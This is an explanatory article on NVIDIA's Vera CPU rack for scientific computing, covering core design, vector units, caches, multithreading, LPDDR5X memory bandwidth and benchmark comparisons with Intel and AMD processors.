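# NVIDIA's Vera CPU rack for scientific computing

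## What NVIDIA announced, and why some simulations still run on CPUs

NVIDIA's Vera CPU rack for high-performance computing (the "HPC rack") is a liquid-cooled cabinet of 192 server processors for scientific simulation. High-performance computing (HPC) uses many linked processors for one large calculation, such as a climate projection or the motion of the atoms in a protein. NVIDIA became known for its graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large AI models, but the HPC rack computes entirely on central processors (CPUs). Each CPU is a Vera, an 88-core chip that NVIDIA also sells in other systems.

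NVIDIA (2026) announced the HPC rack on 16 November 2026, in the week of SC26, the annual supercomputing conference. *Nvidia claims Vera CPU can gain up to 39% performance boost* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company also used the event to argue that software tuning could make Vera faster. The rack is intended for research centres that run climate models, molecular dynamics (simulations of moving atoms) and other workloads that NVIDIA calls "unaccelerated". It is also intended for "agentic science", in which an AI system plans the steps, runs simulations and uses the results to choose the next step. Ian Buck, who heads the company's HPC business, said in the release that simulations need CPUs "that can keep large datasets moving". NVIDIA reported a lead over x86 processors, the Intel and AMD chips that dominate this market, in its own tests with the fluid-flow program OpenFOAM. It also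 named the German climate computing centre DKRZ as a customer.

Dell Technologies, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro will sell the rack. NVIDIA expects the first ones in early 2027 and has not disclosed prices, according to Guerrero (2026) in *NVIDIA lanza sistema de 192 procesadores Vera para simulaciones científicas*. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA's Vera CPU Takes Aim at x86 in Scientific Computing* (2026) gives the same date. A research centre comparing offers at the end of 2026 can test Vera in single servers, but it cannot yet work out what running simulations on a full rack would cost.

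### From core to cluster

A core is the part of a processor that reads and executes a program's instructions. A thread is one stream of those instructions. Some cores can work on two threads at once, which is how Vera's 88 cores run 176 threads. A socket is one processor package on a circuit board. A node is a complete computer with its own memory, normally its own operating system, and one or more sockets. Manufacturers offer Vera servers with one or two sockets. A cluster is many nodes joined by a network, and nearly every modern supercomputer is a cluster.

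For a programmer, the important boundary is between nodes. All the cores in a node can read the same memory, but they normally cannot read another node's memory directly, so the program has to send the data across the network. Most scientific codes do this through MPI (Message Passing Interface), a standard set of operations for exchanging messages between the parts of a parallel program.

A weather model, for example, divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and stores temperature, pressure, wind and humidity for each cell. At the start of a run, the program splits the grid into blocks and assigns each block to one process, a running copy of the program with its own share of memory. At each time step, every process receives the values just outside its block from the processes that hold the neighbouring blocks, computes the state of its own cells a few seconds or minutes later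 in simulated time, and sends out its edge values for the next step. From time to time, all the processes also need the same number, such as the longest time step that is numerically safe everywhere on the grid. MPI's allreduce operation combines a value from every process and returns the result to all of them, so no process can continue until the slowest has contributed.

Adding processors to a job of fixed size makes the blocks smaller, and smaller blocks have more surface relative to their volume. A cubic block of 100 cells on a side contains a million cells and needs a layer of 60,000 values from its neighbours, or 6% of its cell count. If it is split into eight cubes of 50 cells on a side, each contains 125,000 cells and needs 15,000 outside values, or 12%. Each block then requires an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the communication. With enough processors, exchanging data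 takes longer than computing, so a cluster for simulation needs a fast network as well as fast chips.

### Two limits on speed

Within a single processor, speed similarly depends on both arithmetic and data movement. Before a core can add two numbers, it has to fetch them from cache (the small, fast memory on the chip) or, if they aren't there, from main memory. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a processor can move to and from main memory each second. A program is compute-bound if the speed of arithmetic limits it, and memory-bound if the speed of data movement does.

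The roofline model, which Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published in 2009, puts both limits into one formula:

attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic rate, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

The last term is the number of arithmetic operations the program performs for each byte it moves to or from main memory. The other two quantities describe the processor. The model is named for the shape of its graph, in which attainable speed rises with operations per byte and then levels off.

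A simple loop might multiply each element of one long list by a constant, add the matching element of a second list and store the sum in a third. Each pass performs two arithmetic operations. In the usual 8-byte format, it also reads two numbers and writes one, so it moves at least 24 bytes, or 12 bytes per operation. NVIDIA gives Vera's memory bandwidth as up to 1.2 terabytes per second. At that rate, the loop cannot exceed 100 billion operations per second, however quickly the cores compute. If the processor's arithmetic peak were 6 trillion operations per second (a round number for illustration, not Vera's specification), the loop would use less than 2% of it. Doubling the bandwidth would therefore double the loop's speed, but doubling the arithmetic peak would not make it faster.

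Multiplying two large matrices, by contrast, can be limited by arithmetic speed rather than memory bandwidth. For *n* × *n* matrices, the standard method takes about 2*n*³ operations and moves 24*n*² bytes if the program reads each input once and writes the result once. That is *n*/12 operations per byte, or 100 when *n* = 1,200. At that ratio, the same memory could supply data for 120 trillion operations per second, twenty times the illustrative peak. To get near that ratio, the program must reuse data in cache, which good matrix libraries do.

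Many weather, climate and fluid codes resemble the first loop more than the matrix product, because they sweep over large grids and do modest arithmetic on each value. But HPC also includes programs that spend their time on large matrix products and would gain little from more bandwidth. Supermicro, which sells Vera racks, therefore generalizes too broadly when it describes HPC work as memory-bandwidth intensive. Buyers need to know where their own programs fall on the roofline to judge how much more bandwidth would help.

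### Why "unaccelerated" codes remain

Bandwidth alone does not explain why anyone would choose a CPU. High-end GPUs have faster main memory than server CPUs, so a memory-bound program that runs well on a GPU usually runs faster there. NVIDIA makes this argument itself. In June 2026 NVIDIA (2026) presented Vera Rubin, the platform that pairs Vera with its Rubin GPUs, as a machine for climate modelling and computational fluid dynamics. It also listed molecular dynamics among the uses of a planned Vera Rubin supercomputer in California. Five months later it listed climate modelling and molecular dynamics first among the unaccelerated workloads for the HPC rack.

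The two releases are consistent if "unaccelerated" refers to individual programs rather than whole fields of science. In scientific computing, an accelerator is usually a GPU. One climate model may have a mature GPU version while another has none, and a single model may run its ocean on CPUs and its atmosphere on GPUs.

Part of the reason is how the chips work. A CPU core uses much of its circuitry to finish one thread quickly. It predicts which way the program will branch, starts on later instructions while earlier ones wait for data, and keeps recently used values in large caches. A GPU has far more arithmetic units with much simpler control, and it switches among thousands of threads to keep working while some wait for memory. On NVIDIA's GPUs, the threads run in groups of 32 that normally execute the same instruction together. This works very well when every grid cell needs the same calculation.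 But if a cloud routine handles cells with ice differently from cells with rain, and a group's threads are split evenly between the two, the GPU generally has to run the two paths one after the other, with half the group idle each time. Codes with many such branches, irregular data structures or too little parallel work run much slower on a GPU than its peak figures suggest.

Many of the other simulations still run on CPUs because their code is old and large. Such code has often grown over decades, in Fortran or C++, through the work of many people who have since moved on. To port it to GPUs, programmers have to find the loops that take the most time, rewrite or annotate them, and rearrange the data so that it stays in GPU memory between steps. Scientists then have to validate the new version. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and tiny differences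 grow in a chaotic system such as the atmosphere. The scientists therefore can't expect identical digits and must show that the new version produces the same climate statistically. Their colleagues keep changing the original code while this work is under way.

Moving only part of a simulation to a GPU often speeds it up less than hoped. Suppose a team moves the routines that account for 60% of the run time and makes them ten times faster. The run still takes 46% of its original time, 40 points for the routines left on the CPU and 6 for those on the GPU, so it is about 2.2 times faster overall. If the CPU and GPU routines alternate, the GPU also sits idle for 87% of the run. To make the whole run about seven times faster with the same tenfold GPU speedup, the team would have to move routines that account for 95% of the original run time.

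For a centre with a code of this kind, buying a faster CPU costs less than porting the whole code to GPUs, even where the port would run faster. Vera uses the Arm instruction set, so x86 programs need recompiling, but that is a much smaller job than redesigning them for GPUs. Guerrero reports that NVIDIA has worked with supercomputing centres so that scientific programs run better on Vera without a rewrite. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in this work, because a centre that leaves its codes on CPUs would otherwise buy the processors from Intel or AMD.

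### From Grace to the HPC rack

Vera is NVIDIA's second server CPU. The company announced the first, the 72-core Grace, in 2021 and showed a CPU-only version at its GTC conference in 2022. 3DTested's *nvidia unveils details of new 88 core vera cpus* dates the line from 2022. Grace used cores designed by the British firm Arm. For Vera, NVIDIA designed its own core, Olympus, and *NVIDIA Vera* (Moore, Green and McIntosh-Smith, 2026) identifies it as the company's first custom core for data centres. NVIDIA calls Vera its "first fully custom data center CPU" because of this change.

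Scientific computing was a secondary market for Vera at first. NVIDIA (2026) launched Vera on 16 March 2026 as a processor for AI agents and for reinforcement learning, the training of models by trial and reward. It also announced a rack of 256 Vera CPUs, which it rated at more than 22,500 simultaneous environments, each running independently. The rack has 22,528 cores, or about one per environment. According to NVIDIA's product page for the rack, when an AI agent writes code or uses a tool, a CPU has to run it in a sandbox that keeps it apart from other work. The March release listed HPC last among the uses for smaller Vera servers. NVIDIA had released no specific benchmark results when heise's *Nvidia attacks AMD and Intel with ARM server processor Vera* appeared, so outsiders had little basis for judging the processor in the early months.

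Supercomputer buyers could nevertheless get the chip from the start, because HPE (2026) also added Vera to its Cray GX5000 supercomputers in March. The Cray version takes up to 16 Vera CPUs on a blade (a slim removable unit) and up to 640 in a rack, according to CIO&Leader's *HPE and NVIDIA unveils next-generation AI factory and supercomputing systems*. The later HPC rack holds less than a third as many. 24/7 Wall St. overlooked HPE's offer when it described November's product, which came eight months later, as the first standalone CPU attack on x86 in scientific computing.

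NVIDIA delivered the first Vera systems by hand to AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (TweakTown, *NVIDIA hand-delivers the first Vera CPU systems*). In its March release, NVIDIA had said Vera would be available to everyone else in the second half of 2026, and at its GTC Taipei event it said availability would start in the fall. Supermicro (2026) introduced its 256-CPU rack on 22 October. ServerNews' *Dell представила системы на NVIDIA Vera и первую стойку для инференса* (2026), published the next day, describes a Dell rack with the same number of processors. By 28 October, customers of Oracle's cloud could rent Vera without GPUs, as Roach (2026) reported in *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment*.

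The HPC rack followed in November with 192 CPUs, a quarter fewer than the 256-CPU rack. It also has less total memory bandwidth. NVIDIA gives more than 200 terabytes per second, while Supermicro advertises "up to 300" for the larger machine. Supermicro was already recommending that machine for HPC as well as for agents. NVIDIA's case for a separate scientific product therefore depends heavily on the network between the processors. Thousands of sandboxes can run independently, but the processes of a weather model exchange edge values at every step. NVIDIA connected the HPC rack's CPUs with InfiniBand, a type of network long common in supercomputers, to carry that traffic.

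## How the Vera processor executes scientific code

Vera has 88 identical Olympus cores. Each core is wide, meaning it handles many instructions in each clock cycle, the chip's basic unit of time. Its vector units, which apply one instruction to several numbers at once, are narrow by Intel and AMD standards. This combination explains much of Vera's behaviour on scientific code.

### An instruction's path through the core

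A compiler turns each pass of the multiply-and-add loop from the previous section into two loads from memory, one instruction that multiplies and adds, and one store. A few more instructions advance a counter and jump back to the top of the loop.

That jump is a branch, and the core has to predict its outcome because it fetches the next instructions before the outcome has been computed. The branch at the end of a loop is easy to predict, because the program jumps back every time except the last, but a test for ice in a cloud is much harder. Olympus uses what NVIDIA calls a neural branch predictor and can process two taken branches per cycle. A taken branch sends the program somewhere other than the next instruction, which usually ends the run of instructions that a core can fetch at once. Handling two per cycle therefore helps most in code with only a few instructions between jumps. NVIDIA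 had interpreters, compilers and AI agents in mind, and long regular loops over a grid benefit less. ServeTheHome's *Diving Deeper on NVIDIA’s Vera CPU* notes that the company has not explained how the predictor works.

The core then fetches up to 16 instructions per cycle and decodes up to ten, translating them into the operations its hardware performs. Moore and colleagues compare this with six operations per cycle for the cores in Grace and Granite Rapids (Intel's current Xeon generation) and eight for those in Turin (AMD's EPYC generation). These figures are only a rough guide to speed. In their tests on Vera, a well-tuned molecular docking program completed 4.32 instructions per cycle, and a neutron simulation completed 1.17.

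Most of the shortfall comes from waiting. The multiply-add in the loop cannot start until both loads finish. In the meantime, Olympus begins the loads for later passes, picking instructions out of order from a large pool as their inputs become ready. NVIDIA has not disclosed how many instructions the pool holds. White-paper text reprinted in GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera CPU Architecture* describes two other ways to reduce waiting. With memory renaming, the core passes a recently stored value straight to the instruction that needs it, without waiting for a load. With value prediction, the core continues with a predicted result, based on a value that has been stable in the past, and checks it afterwards. Value prediction probably does little for a temperature field whose values change at every step, although it may help with the bookkeeping around the arithmetic.

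Each instruction that is ready to run goes to an execution pipeline. NVIDIA's *Olympus CPU Core Software Optimization Guide* (2025) lists eight pipelines for integer work, six for vector and floating-point work, four for loads and two for storing data. The white paper lists eight simple integer units and two complex ones, but the guide shows that the two complex units are among the eight.

Each multiply-add in the loop needs two loads, and the core can start at most four loads per cycle, so it can perform at most two multiply-adds per cycle. Four of the six vector pipelines therefore have no multiply-add to do, even if all the data is in the core's fastest cache.

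### Narrow vector units

Each of the six vector units is 128 bits wide and holds two numbers in the usual 8-byte format, known as double precision. A fused multiply-add computes *a* × *b* + *c* in one instruction and counts as two operations. The peak for one core is therefore:

6 units × 2 numbers × 2 operations = 24 double-precision operations per cycle

NVIDIA's guide supports the calculation, since it gives a maximum rate of six vector multiply-adds per cycle. Grace has four units of the same width and reaches 16.

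Turin and Granite Rapids have 512-bit vector units, each of which holds eight double-precision numbers and performs 16 operations per cycle. A core with two of these units, the usual arrangement in current x86 server chips, performs 32. A 96-core processor of that kind would have a peak of 3,072 operations per cycle, against 2,112 for Vera's 88 cores, or about 45% more at the same clock speed. Actual clock speeds differ, and some x86 chips slow down during heavy vector work, so the gap in practice can be larger or smaller.

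Vera performs worst against x86 chips on compute-bound programs whose inner loops fill wide vectors. Moore and colleagues tested miniBUDE, a small program that represents the main calculation in molecular docking, the search for how two molecules fit together. Its data almost always fits in the first cache, so memory has little effect on its speed. Turin ran it 2.38 times as fast as Vera. Each Vera core had to issue 3.91 times as many instructions as a Turin core, close to the fourfold difference in vector width. Vera's wide core partly made up for this by completing 1.81 times as many instructions per cycle. GROMACS, a widely used molecular dynamics package with hand-tuned vector code, also ran faster on the x86 chips. Large matrix products may also run slower on Vera because of its narrower vectors.

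Moore and colleagues connect Vera's modest arithmetic performance to NVIDIA's preference for running compute-bound work on GPUs. That preference is reasonable for GROMACS, which has a GPU version. Research centres whose compute-bound code has no GPU version benefit less from Vera than centres with memory-bound code.

Many narrow units are an advantage in code that vectorizes poorly, because wide vectors help only if the compiler uses them. On Granite Rapids, the compiler used 256-bit instructions for miniBUDE, which left much of the chip's arithmetic speed unused. If a loop is too irregular to vectorize, each unit works on one number at a time. Olympus can still start six multiply-adds per cycle, or 12 operations, while a core with two multiply-add units can perform only four operations.

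The Bristol tests also included EP, a benchmark that generates random numbers and is meant to estimate floating-point capability. It ran slower on both x86 chips than on Vera or even Grace. The researchers measured processor utilization of 53% on Granite Rapids and 61% on Turin, compared with 99% on Vera, and could not explain the difference. Until the difference is explained, EP is poor evidence for how the three designs compare at arithmetic.

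### Caches and prefetchers

Each Olympus core has a 64 KiB instruction cache and a 96 KiB data cache (a KiB is 1,024 bytes), backed by a private 2 MiB second-level cache. All 88 cores share a 164 MiB third-level cache. Together, the private second-level caches hold slightly more than the shared cache, an unusual arrangement that Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers* remarks on.

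The second-level cache holds 262,144 double-precision numbers, enough for one value per cell in a cube 64 cells on a side. The block of a million cells in the earlier weather example needs 8 megabytes for temperature alone, nearly four times that capacity. If each of the 88 cores had such a block, the temperatures would fill 704 megabytes, with as much again for each value stored for pressure, wind and humidity. A simulation of that size has to bring its data from main memory at every step. Programs that divide their data into small pieces and finish with each piece before moving on can make much better use of the caches.

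Prefetchers reduce the waiting by bringing data into cache before the program requests it. The simplest kind detects that a program is reading consecutive addresses and fetches the next few. Olympus has five kinds: stream, indirect, correlated-miss, spatial and graph.

The graph prefetcher is relevant to scientific codes that use irregular meshes or sparse matrices (matrices that are mostly zeros). These codes read a position from one list and use it to find a value in another, a pattern programmers write as x[col[j]]. An ordinary prefetcher cannot fetch the value early because the value's address depends on a position that the processor has not yet loaded. According to the white paper, Olympus detects the link between the two lists, then reads ahead in the first and fetches the matching values from the second. ServeTheHome knows of no similar prefetcher from AMD or Intel.

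The correlated-miss prefetcher makes Vera's caches harder to measure. It records the sequence of addresses that were missing from cache, and if the same sequence starts again, it fetches the rest in advance. Moore and colleagues used a pointer-chasing test to measure cache latency (the delay between requesting a value and receiving it). Each location in an array held the address of the next, in random order, so the processor could not start one load until the previous one had finished. On a conventional chip, the time per load jumps whenever the array outgrows a level of cache, as it did on Turin and Granite Rapids.

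Vera's time per load stayed close to the first-level cache figure after the array had outgrown that cache, then rose gradually. The test accessed the array in a random order but repeated the same order on every lap. Because the first lap was untimed, the prefetcher had already encountered that order when timing began. Vera was the fastest of the four chips for arrays of up to 128 MiB, but for much of that range the test was measuring how well the prefetcher predicted a repeated order.

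The researchers could not switch off individual prefetchers, so they did not obtain Vera's true first- and second-level cache latencies. NVIDIA's guide gives a latency of four cycles for a load that hits the first-level cache, or six for a vector load, and its white paper gives about ten for the second-level cache. The Bristol test neither confirms nor contradicts these numbers. A test that took a new random route on every lap would remove this prefetcher's advantage. Moore and colleagues nevertheless credit "lower cache latencies" for part of Vera's lead over Grace in IS, an integer-sorting benchmark. That explanation also calls for caution, because the test did not establish the first- and second-level latencies.

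Real programs can benefit from the prefetcher too. A solver that improves its answer by repeated passes over one sparse matrix reads the same irregular addresses in the same order each time, much like the test. A simulation of particles on random paths does not repeat its reads in this way. The benefit also disappears once the data is too large for the third-level cache.

The sparse-matrix benchmark CG shows another limit. It solves a system of equations by repeatedly multiplying by an irregular matrix, which should suit Olympus. Vera beat Turin on a smaller problem, but Turin was 1.22 times as fast on a larger one. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor must translate into physical ones, and it keeps recent translations in a small table called a TLB. On the larger problem, the translation Vera needed was missing from this table 0.194 times per operation, compared with 0.0021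 times for Turin. The Bristol team concluded that address translation was slowing Vera down, even though Vera has far more memory bandwidth than Turin.

### Two threads on one core

An Olympus core has six units that can each start one multiply-add per cycle, and each result normally takes four cycles to reach an instruction that depends on it. Keeping all six units busy therefore takes 24 independent multiply-adds in progress at once. Running sums need only 12, because the core has a shortcut for them. If each calculation depends on the one before, nearly all of this capacity goes unused.

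A second thread on the same core can use execution capacity that the first leaves idle. In Intel's version, Hyper-Threading, each thread has its own registers and a share of some buffers, but the two compete for the execution units every cycle. If one thread has no instructions ready, the other can use almost the whole core.

NVIDIA's Spatial Multithreading instead divides nearly all of the core between the two threads, which share mainly the caches. Each thread can pass at most five operations per cycle to the execution hardware, compared with ten for a thread running alone, and most kinds of instruction run at half the rate. The core's peak remains 24 operations per cycle, with 12 for each thread. The core detects when the second thread is idle and gives its resources back to the first. A firmware setting can also leave the vector units undivided unless both threads are running vector instructions.

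With this arrangement, a busy thread cannot use the half that belongs to a thread waiting for memory, but neither thread can slow the other by occupying its execution units. NVIDIA presents this as a benefit for AI agents in neighbouring sandboxes, where one customer's work should not delay another's. More consistent thread speeds might also help an MPI program, because every process waits for the slowest at each allreduce. However, Moore and colleagues measured total speed and not the variation between threads, so this idea is plausible but untested.

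Their results with two threads per core range from almost double the speed to a loss of more than a third. The largest gain came from Neutral, a small program that follows neutrons through a mesh along random paths and spends much of its time waiting for memory. With one thread per core, it completed only 1.17 instructions per cycle, so half of a ten-wide core was more than enough for each thread. While one thread waited, the other could work or wait for its own data. Instructions per cycle rose to 2.31, the share of cache misses barely changed, and the program ran 1.91 times as fast.

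EP also gained, running 1.39 times as fast. Its threads are independent, but each is largely a chain of steps in which every step needs the previous result. One chain cannot use the core's full capacity. With two running side by side, the core completed 1.43 times as many instructions per cycle as with one.

With two threads per core, FT, which computes three-dimensional Fourier transforms, ran a large problem at 0.61 times its single-thread speed. The caches are the main part of the core that Spatial Multithreading does not divide, so two threads, each with its own data, had to share the 2 MiB that one thread had used alone. Loads that missed the second-level cache rose 3.4-fold, and those that also missed the third level rose 5.5-fold. On a smaller problem, the second thread made almost no difference. When the researchers cut the program's block factor, which sets how much data it handles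 at a time, from 32 to 8, the large problem ran 1.13 times as fast with two threads per core as with one. FT's slowdown was therefore largely due to tuning, but a user who turned on the second thread and changed nothing else would have lost time on the large problem.

The NAS suite, which includes EP, FT, IS and CG, has nine benchmarks, and four of the nine gained from a second thread per core. Across the full scientific applications, the average speedup was 1.11 times, while Hyper-Threading averaged 1.05 times on the applications where it helped. There is no comparable AMD figure because the cloud server with the Turin chip did not offer a second thread. The researchers ran each NAS benchmark and Neutral once per setting, so a difference of a few per cent means little. Testing with both one and two threads per core is worthwhile for anyone who plans to run the same code on Vera for years.

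The operating system can also reduce performance. A Vera chip has 176 logical processors under Linux, two per core. If Linux puts two busy threads on one core while another is empty, each thread gets only half a core. In *[PATCH] sched/fair*, Righi proposed a change to how Linux picks idle cores. In a matrix multiplication test with 88 threads, one for each core, the change raised average throughput by 23%. Results did not change in a web-server test that kept all 176 logical processors busy, because there were no idle cores to choose from. HPC users can avoid much of this problem by fixing each thread to a core, as the Bristol researchers did.

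### One die for 88 cores

A processor's cores also have to exchange data. When one core reads a value that another has written, the hardware has to find the newest copy and move it across the chip. How long this takes depends partly on whether both cores are on the same die, a single piece of silicon.

NVIDIA put all 88 Vera cores on a single compute die, so messages between cores don't have to leave it. AMD and Intel build large server processors from several compute dies, which are easier to manufacture than one large die. Vera also has several smaller dies around the compute die for memory and input/output, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU in Detail*. NVIDIA lists a bandwidth of 3.4 terabytes per second for the fabric that connects the cores, the shared cache and the memory controllers.

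Moore and colleagues measured the delay between every pair of cores by having one core write to shared memory and the other immediately read it. The slowest pair on Vera took 77 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Turin's cores come in groups of eight, and the delay was only about 27 nanoseconds within a group, the lowest on any of the four chips, but 130 to 244 nanoseconds between groups. Granite Rapids, which has three compute dies, took 45 to 61 nanoseconds within a die and longer between dies, and its average was well above Vera's. NVIDIA compared Vera with another Turin model, and Tom's Hardware reads the charts as showing Turin slightly faster within a group and Vera clearly faster across the chip.

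To estimate roughly how much this matters, suppose that every core holds a number and the program adds them in pairs, then adds the pair sums, and so on. With 88 cores this takes seven rounds, or about 540 nanoseconds at Vera's worst latency. A 96-core Turin also needs seven rounds. Three can stay within the groups of eight and take about 80 nanoseconds in all, but the other four have to cross between groups and add 520 to 976, for a total of 600 to 1,060 nanoseconds. The difference is negligible if the program does this once every few milliseconds. It becomes important in codes that synchronize after very small pieces of work, which are also the first to stop getting faster as users add cores.

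A program that keeps most of its communication within groups of eight threads may still do better on Turin. ServeTheHome reported that the software company Redpanda found a similar pattern when it measured how much data cores could pass to one another. Vera was behind with few cores in use and well ahead by 64. Programmers have less reason to care which core runs which thread on Vera than on Turin, where careful placement can improve performance but has to be worked out for each program.

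## How memory supplies data to the cores

A simulation grid too large for Vera's caches has to be read from main memory at every time step. NVIDIA chose LPDDR5X for that memory, a low-power type first developed for phones, instead of the DDR5 found in most servers. LPDDR5X gives Vera twice the peak bandwidth of AMD's current EPYC chips. The extra bandwidth most helps programs that stream through long arrays, but Vera can be slower than its rivals when a program has to wait for one value at a time.

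### Why LPDDR5X uses less energy

To send a bit, a chip changes the voltage on a wire. The energy this takes grows with the wire's capacitance and the square of the voltage. DDR5 sends data at 1.1 volts and LPDDR5X typically at 0.5, so charging the same wire takes about a fifth of the energy. Vera's memory also sits closer to the processor than DDR5 modules do. The shorter wires have less capacitance, and their cleaner signal allows a higher data rate. LPDDR5X also saves power when idle, according to AMD's *A Look Ahead* (2026). The total saving is smaller than the voltages alone suggest, because the memory chips still spend energy reading and refreshing their cells.

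NVIDIA says Vera's memory uses less than 30 watts, compared with more than 100 watts for DDR5. Its white paper, as reprinted by GamesBeat, gives 30 to 40 watts for a full set of Vera's modules, depending on capacity, and more than 200 watts for a full set of MRDIMMs, a faster kind of DDR5 module. The company's datasheet lists a smaller saving, "half the memory power". If the 30-watt and 100-watt figures apply at full speed, Vera's memory uses about 3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit, and the memory of a DDR5 processor with half the bandwidth uses about 20.

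*LPDDR for General-Purpose and AI Workloads in Large-Scale Data Center Deployments*, by Anjam, Yarlagadda and colleagues, likewise describes LPDDR5X as using a fraction of DDR5's power. They work for Micron, which makes the memory, and Meta. LPDDR5X clearly uses less power, but the size of the saving rests on figures from companies with an interest in it. The saving is also proportionally smaller for the whole server than for the memory alone. With a 450-watt processor, cutting memory power from 100 watts to 30 reduces the combined total by about 13%.

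### From soldered chips to SOCAMM2

Vera's LPDDR memory sits on eight SOCAMM2 modules, small boards that lie flat and press against contacts next to the processor. This keeps the wires short and lets technicians replace or upgrade a module without touching the CPU. Manufacturers normally solder LPDDR chips in place, so buyers have to choose the capacity up front, and one failed chip can mean replacing a whole board. AMD points out that flat modules also allow simpler cold plates, the metal blocks that carry heat away in liquid-cooled machines.

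NVIDIA designed the first SOCAMM itself. Tom's Hardware reported that NVIDIA dropped it from a board for its Blackwell GPUs after failing to keep the modules within temperature limits. JEDEC, the memory industry's standards body, has adopted the successor, SOCAMM2, so several manufacturers can supply compatible modules.

AMD considers error handling the main weakness of LPDDR5X. DDR5 server modules can correct errors across a whole module, and many include spare memory that takes over when a part fails. AMD expects LPDDR5X to suit mainly software that tolerates hardware faults, at least at first. A typical MPI simulation does not tolerate them, because if one node crashes, the whole job stops and restarts from its last saved state. NVIDIA's white paper lists countermeasures, such as error correction, repair of defective memory locations and redirection of traffic away from a failing channel.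 Neither company gives failure rates, which a centre would need to judge the risk for long runs on many nodes. AMD had a reason to favour DDR5, since its current server chips depend on it, but it also plans an LPDDR5X processor, Verano, for 2027.

### Peak bandwidth

Peak bandwidth is the number of transfers per second multiplied by the bytes in each transfer and the number of channels. Vera has 32 channels, each 32 bits (4 bytes) wide, and the memory makes 9,600 million transfers per second:

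9,600 million × 4 bytes × 32 channels = 1,228.8 gigabytes per second (GB/s)

Each of the eight memory modules supplies 153.6 GB/s, for a total of 1,228.8 GB/s, which NVIDIA rounds to 1.2 terabytes per second. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera CPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes the 1,024-bit memory connection as eight 128-bit controllers.

Grace also has 32 channels, but they are half as wide. Moore and colleagues measured their rate at 8,532 million transfers per second, which gives a peak bandwidth of 546 GB/s. Vera's peak is 2.25 times as high, almost entirely because its channels are twice as wide.

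The EPYC system in NVIDIA's white paper has 12 channels of DDR5 per processor, each 8 bytes wide and making 6,400 million transfers per second. Their combined peak is 614.4 GB/s, half of Vera's. Intel's Xeon 6900P series comes closer, supporting 12 channels of MRDIMMs at 8,800 million transfers per second, or 844.8 GB/s.

AMD's next generation, Venice, could have more memory bandwidth than Vera. ServeTheHome lists it with 16 channels at 12,800 million transfers per second, which works out to 1,638 GB/s, a third more than Vera. In the same article, ServeTheHome expects an 88-core Venice to be within roughly 10 to 20% of Vera's bandwidth, which does not fit those specifications. Venice will have up to 256 cores, however, and a 256-core version would have 6.4 GB/s per core, less than half of Vera's 14 GB/s.

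### What programs get in practice

No program reaches the theoretical peak bandwidth, because memory spends time refreshing its cells and switching between reads and writes. STREAM is the standard test of how much bandwidth remains. Its triad test runs the multiply-and-add loop from the first section.

On Vera, Moore and colleagues used lists of 183 million numbers. Each list took up 1.36 GiB, more than eight times the size of the shared cache. They ran one thread per core and took the best of 100 repetitions. Their Vera was an early engineering sample from NVIDIA with a 450-watt power limit. The per-core figures below, and the 12-core figures for Turin, Granite Rapids and Grace, are derived from their results.

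| Processor | Cores | All cores, GB/s | Per core, GB/s | 12 cores, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 88 | 1,088.2 | 12.4 | 725.5 |
| Granite Rapids (Xeon 6975P-C) | 96 | 552.6 | 5.8 | about 213 |
| Grace | 72 | 449.4 | 6.2 | about 286 |
| Turin (EPYC 9R45) | 96 | 332.1 | 3.5 | about 324 |

In the Bristol team's tests, Vera reached 88.6% of its peak memory bandwidth and Grace reached 82.3%. NVIDIA reports that the hardware site Phoronix got 90% on Vera. Tom's Hardware called the Phoronix tests "carefully curated", but the bandwidth result is credible because it closely matches Bristol's. Even the theoretical peak of an MRDIMM Xeon, 844.8 GB/s, is 22% below what the Bristol team measured on Vera.

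The x86 figures apply less widely. Both chips were cloud versions in rented Amazon servers, and the researchers could not calculate their peak bandwidth because it depends on the installed memory. Turin may do better in other servers. NVIDIA's white paper reports 3.1 GB/s per core for a competing x86 processor. If that was the 128-core EPYC 9755 that NVIDIA used in its other tests, the whole chip reached about 397 GB/s, a fifth more than the Turin chip Bristol tested.

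NVIDIA's claim that Vera has more than four times the EPYC's bandwidth per core comes from three differences. Vera's peak bandwidth is twice the EPYC's, Vera divides it among 88 cores rather than 128, and Vera reached 91% of its peak in NVIDIA's test, compared with about 65% for the EPYC. Per processor, Vera's measured bandwidth is about 2.8 times the EPYC's.

The way STREAM counts data may also account for some of the gap. It counts 24 bytes for each pass of the loop, for two numbers read and one written. Many processors first read the old contents of a location they are about to overwrite, which raises the real traffic to 32 bytes. If a chip does this every time, STREAM counts only three quarters of the data moved. How often a processor can skip the extra read depends on its design and on the compiler. Ordinary programs also cause these extra reads, so the STREAM result is still a fair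 guide to their speed, although it can understate how much data the memory delivers.

On Vera, 12 cores reached two thirds of the full bandwidth, and the other 76 added the remaining third. On Turin, 12 cores reached about 98%. The researchers had spread the threads out, with one on each of Turin's 12 groups of cores. When they filled neighbouring cores first, bandwidth grew much more slowly on both x86 chips, while Vera's and Grace's results did not change. Users running a memory-bound program on part of a Vera chip therefore do not have to plan which cores to use.

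### How much arithmetic the memory can support

Triad performs two operations for every 24 bytes it moves. At 1,088.2 GB/s, Vera can therefore complete about 91 billion Triad operations per second, and faster vector units would not raise that rate.

Comparing this with the arithmetic peak requires a clock speed, which NVIDIA had withheld when xpu.pub's *Nvidia Vera’s High-Bandwidth Architecture Targets the Agentic-AI Era* (2026) appeared. The article gives a guess of about 3.6 GHz. With 24 operations per cycle on each of 88 cores, the peak would be 7.6 trillion operations per second, of which triad uses 1.2%. At a sustained 3 GHz it would use 1.4%, so the exact clock speed hardly matters to a program of this kind.

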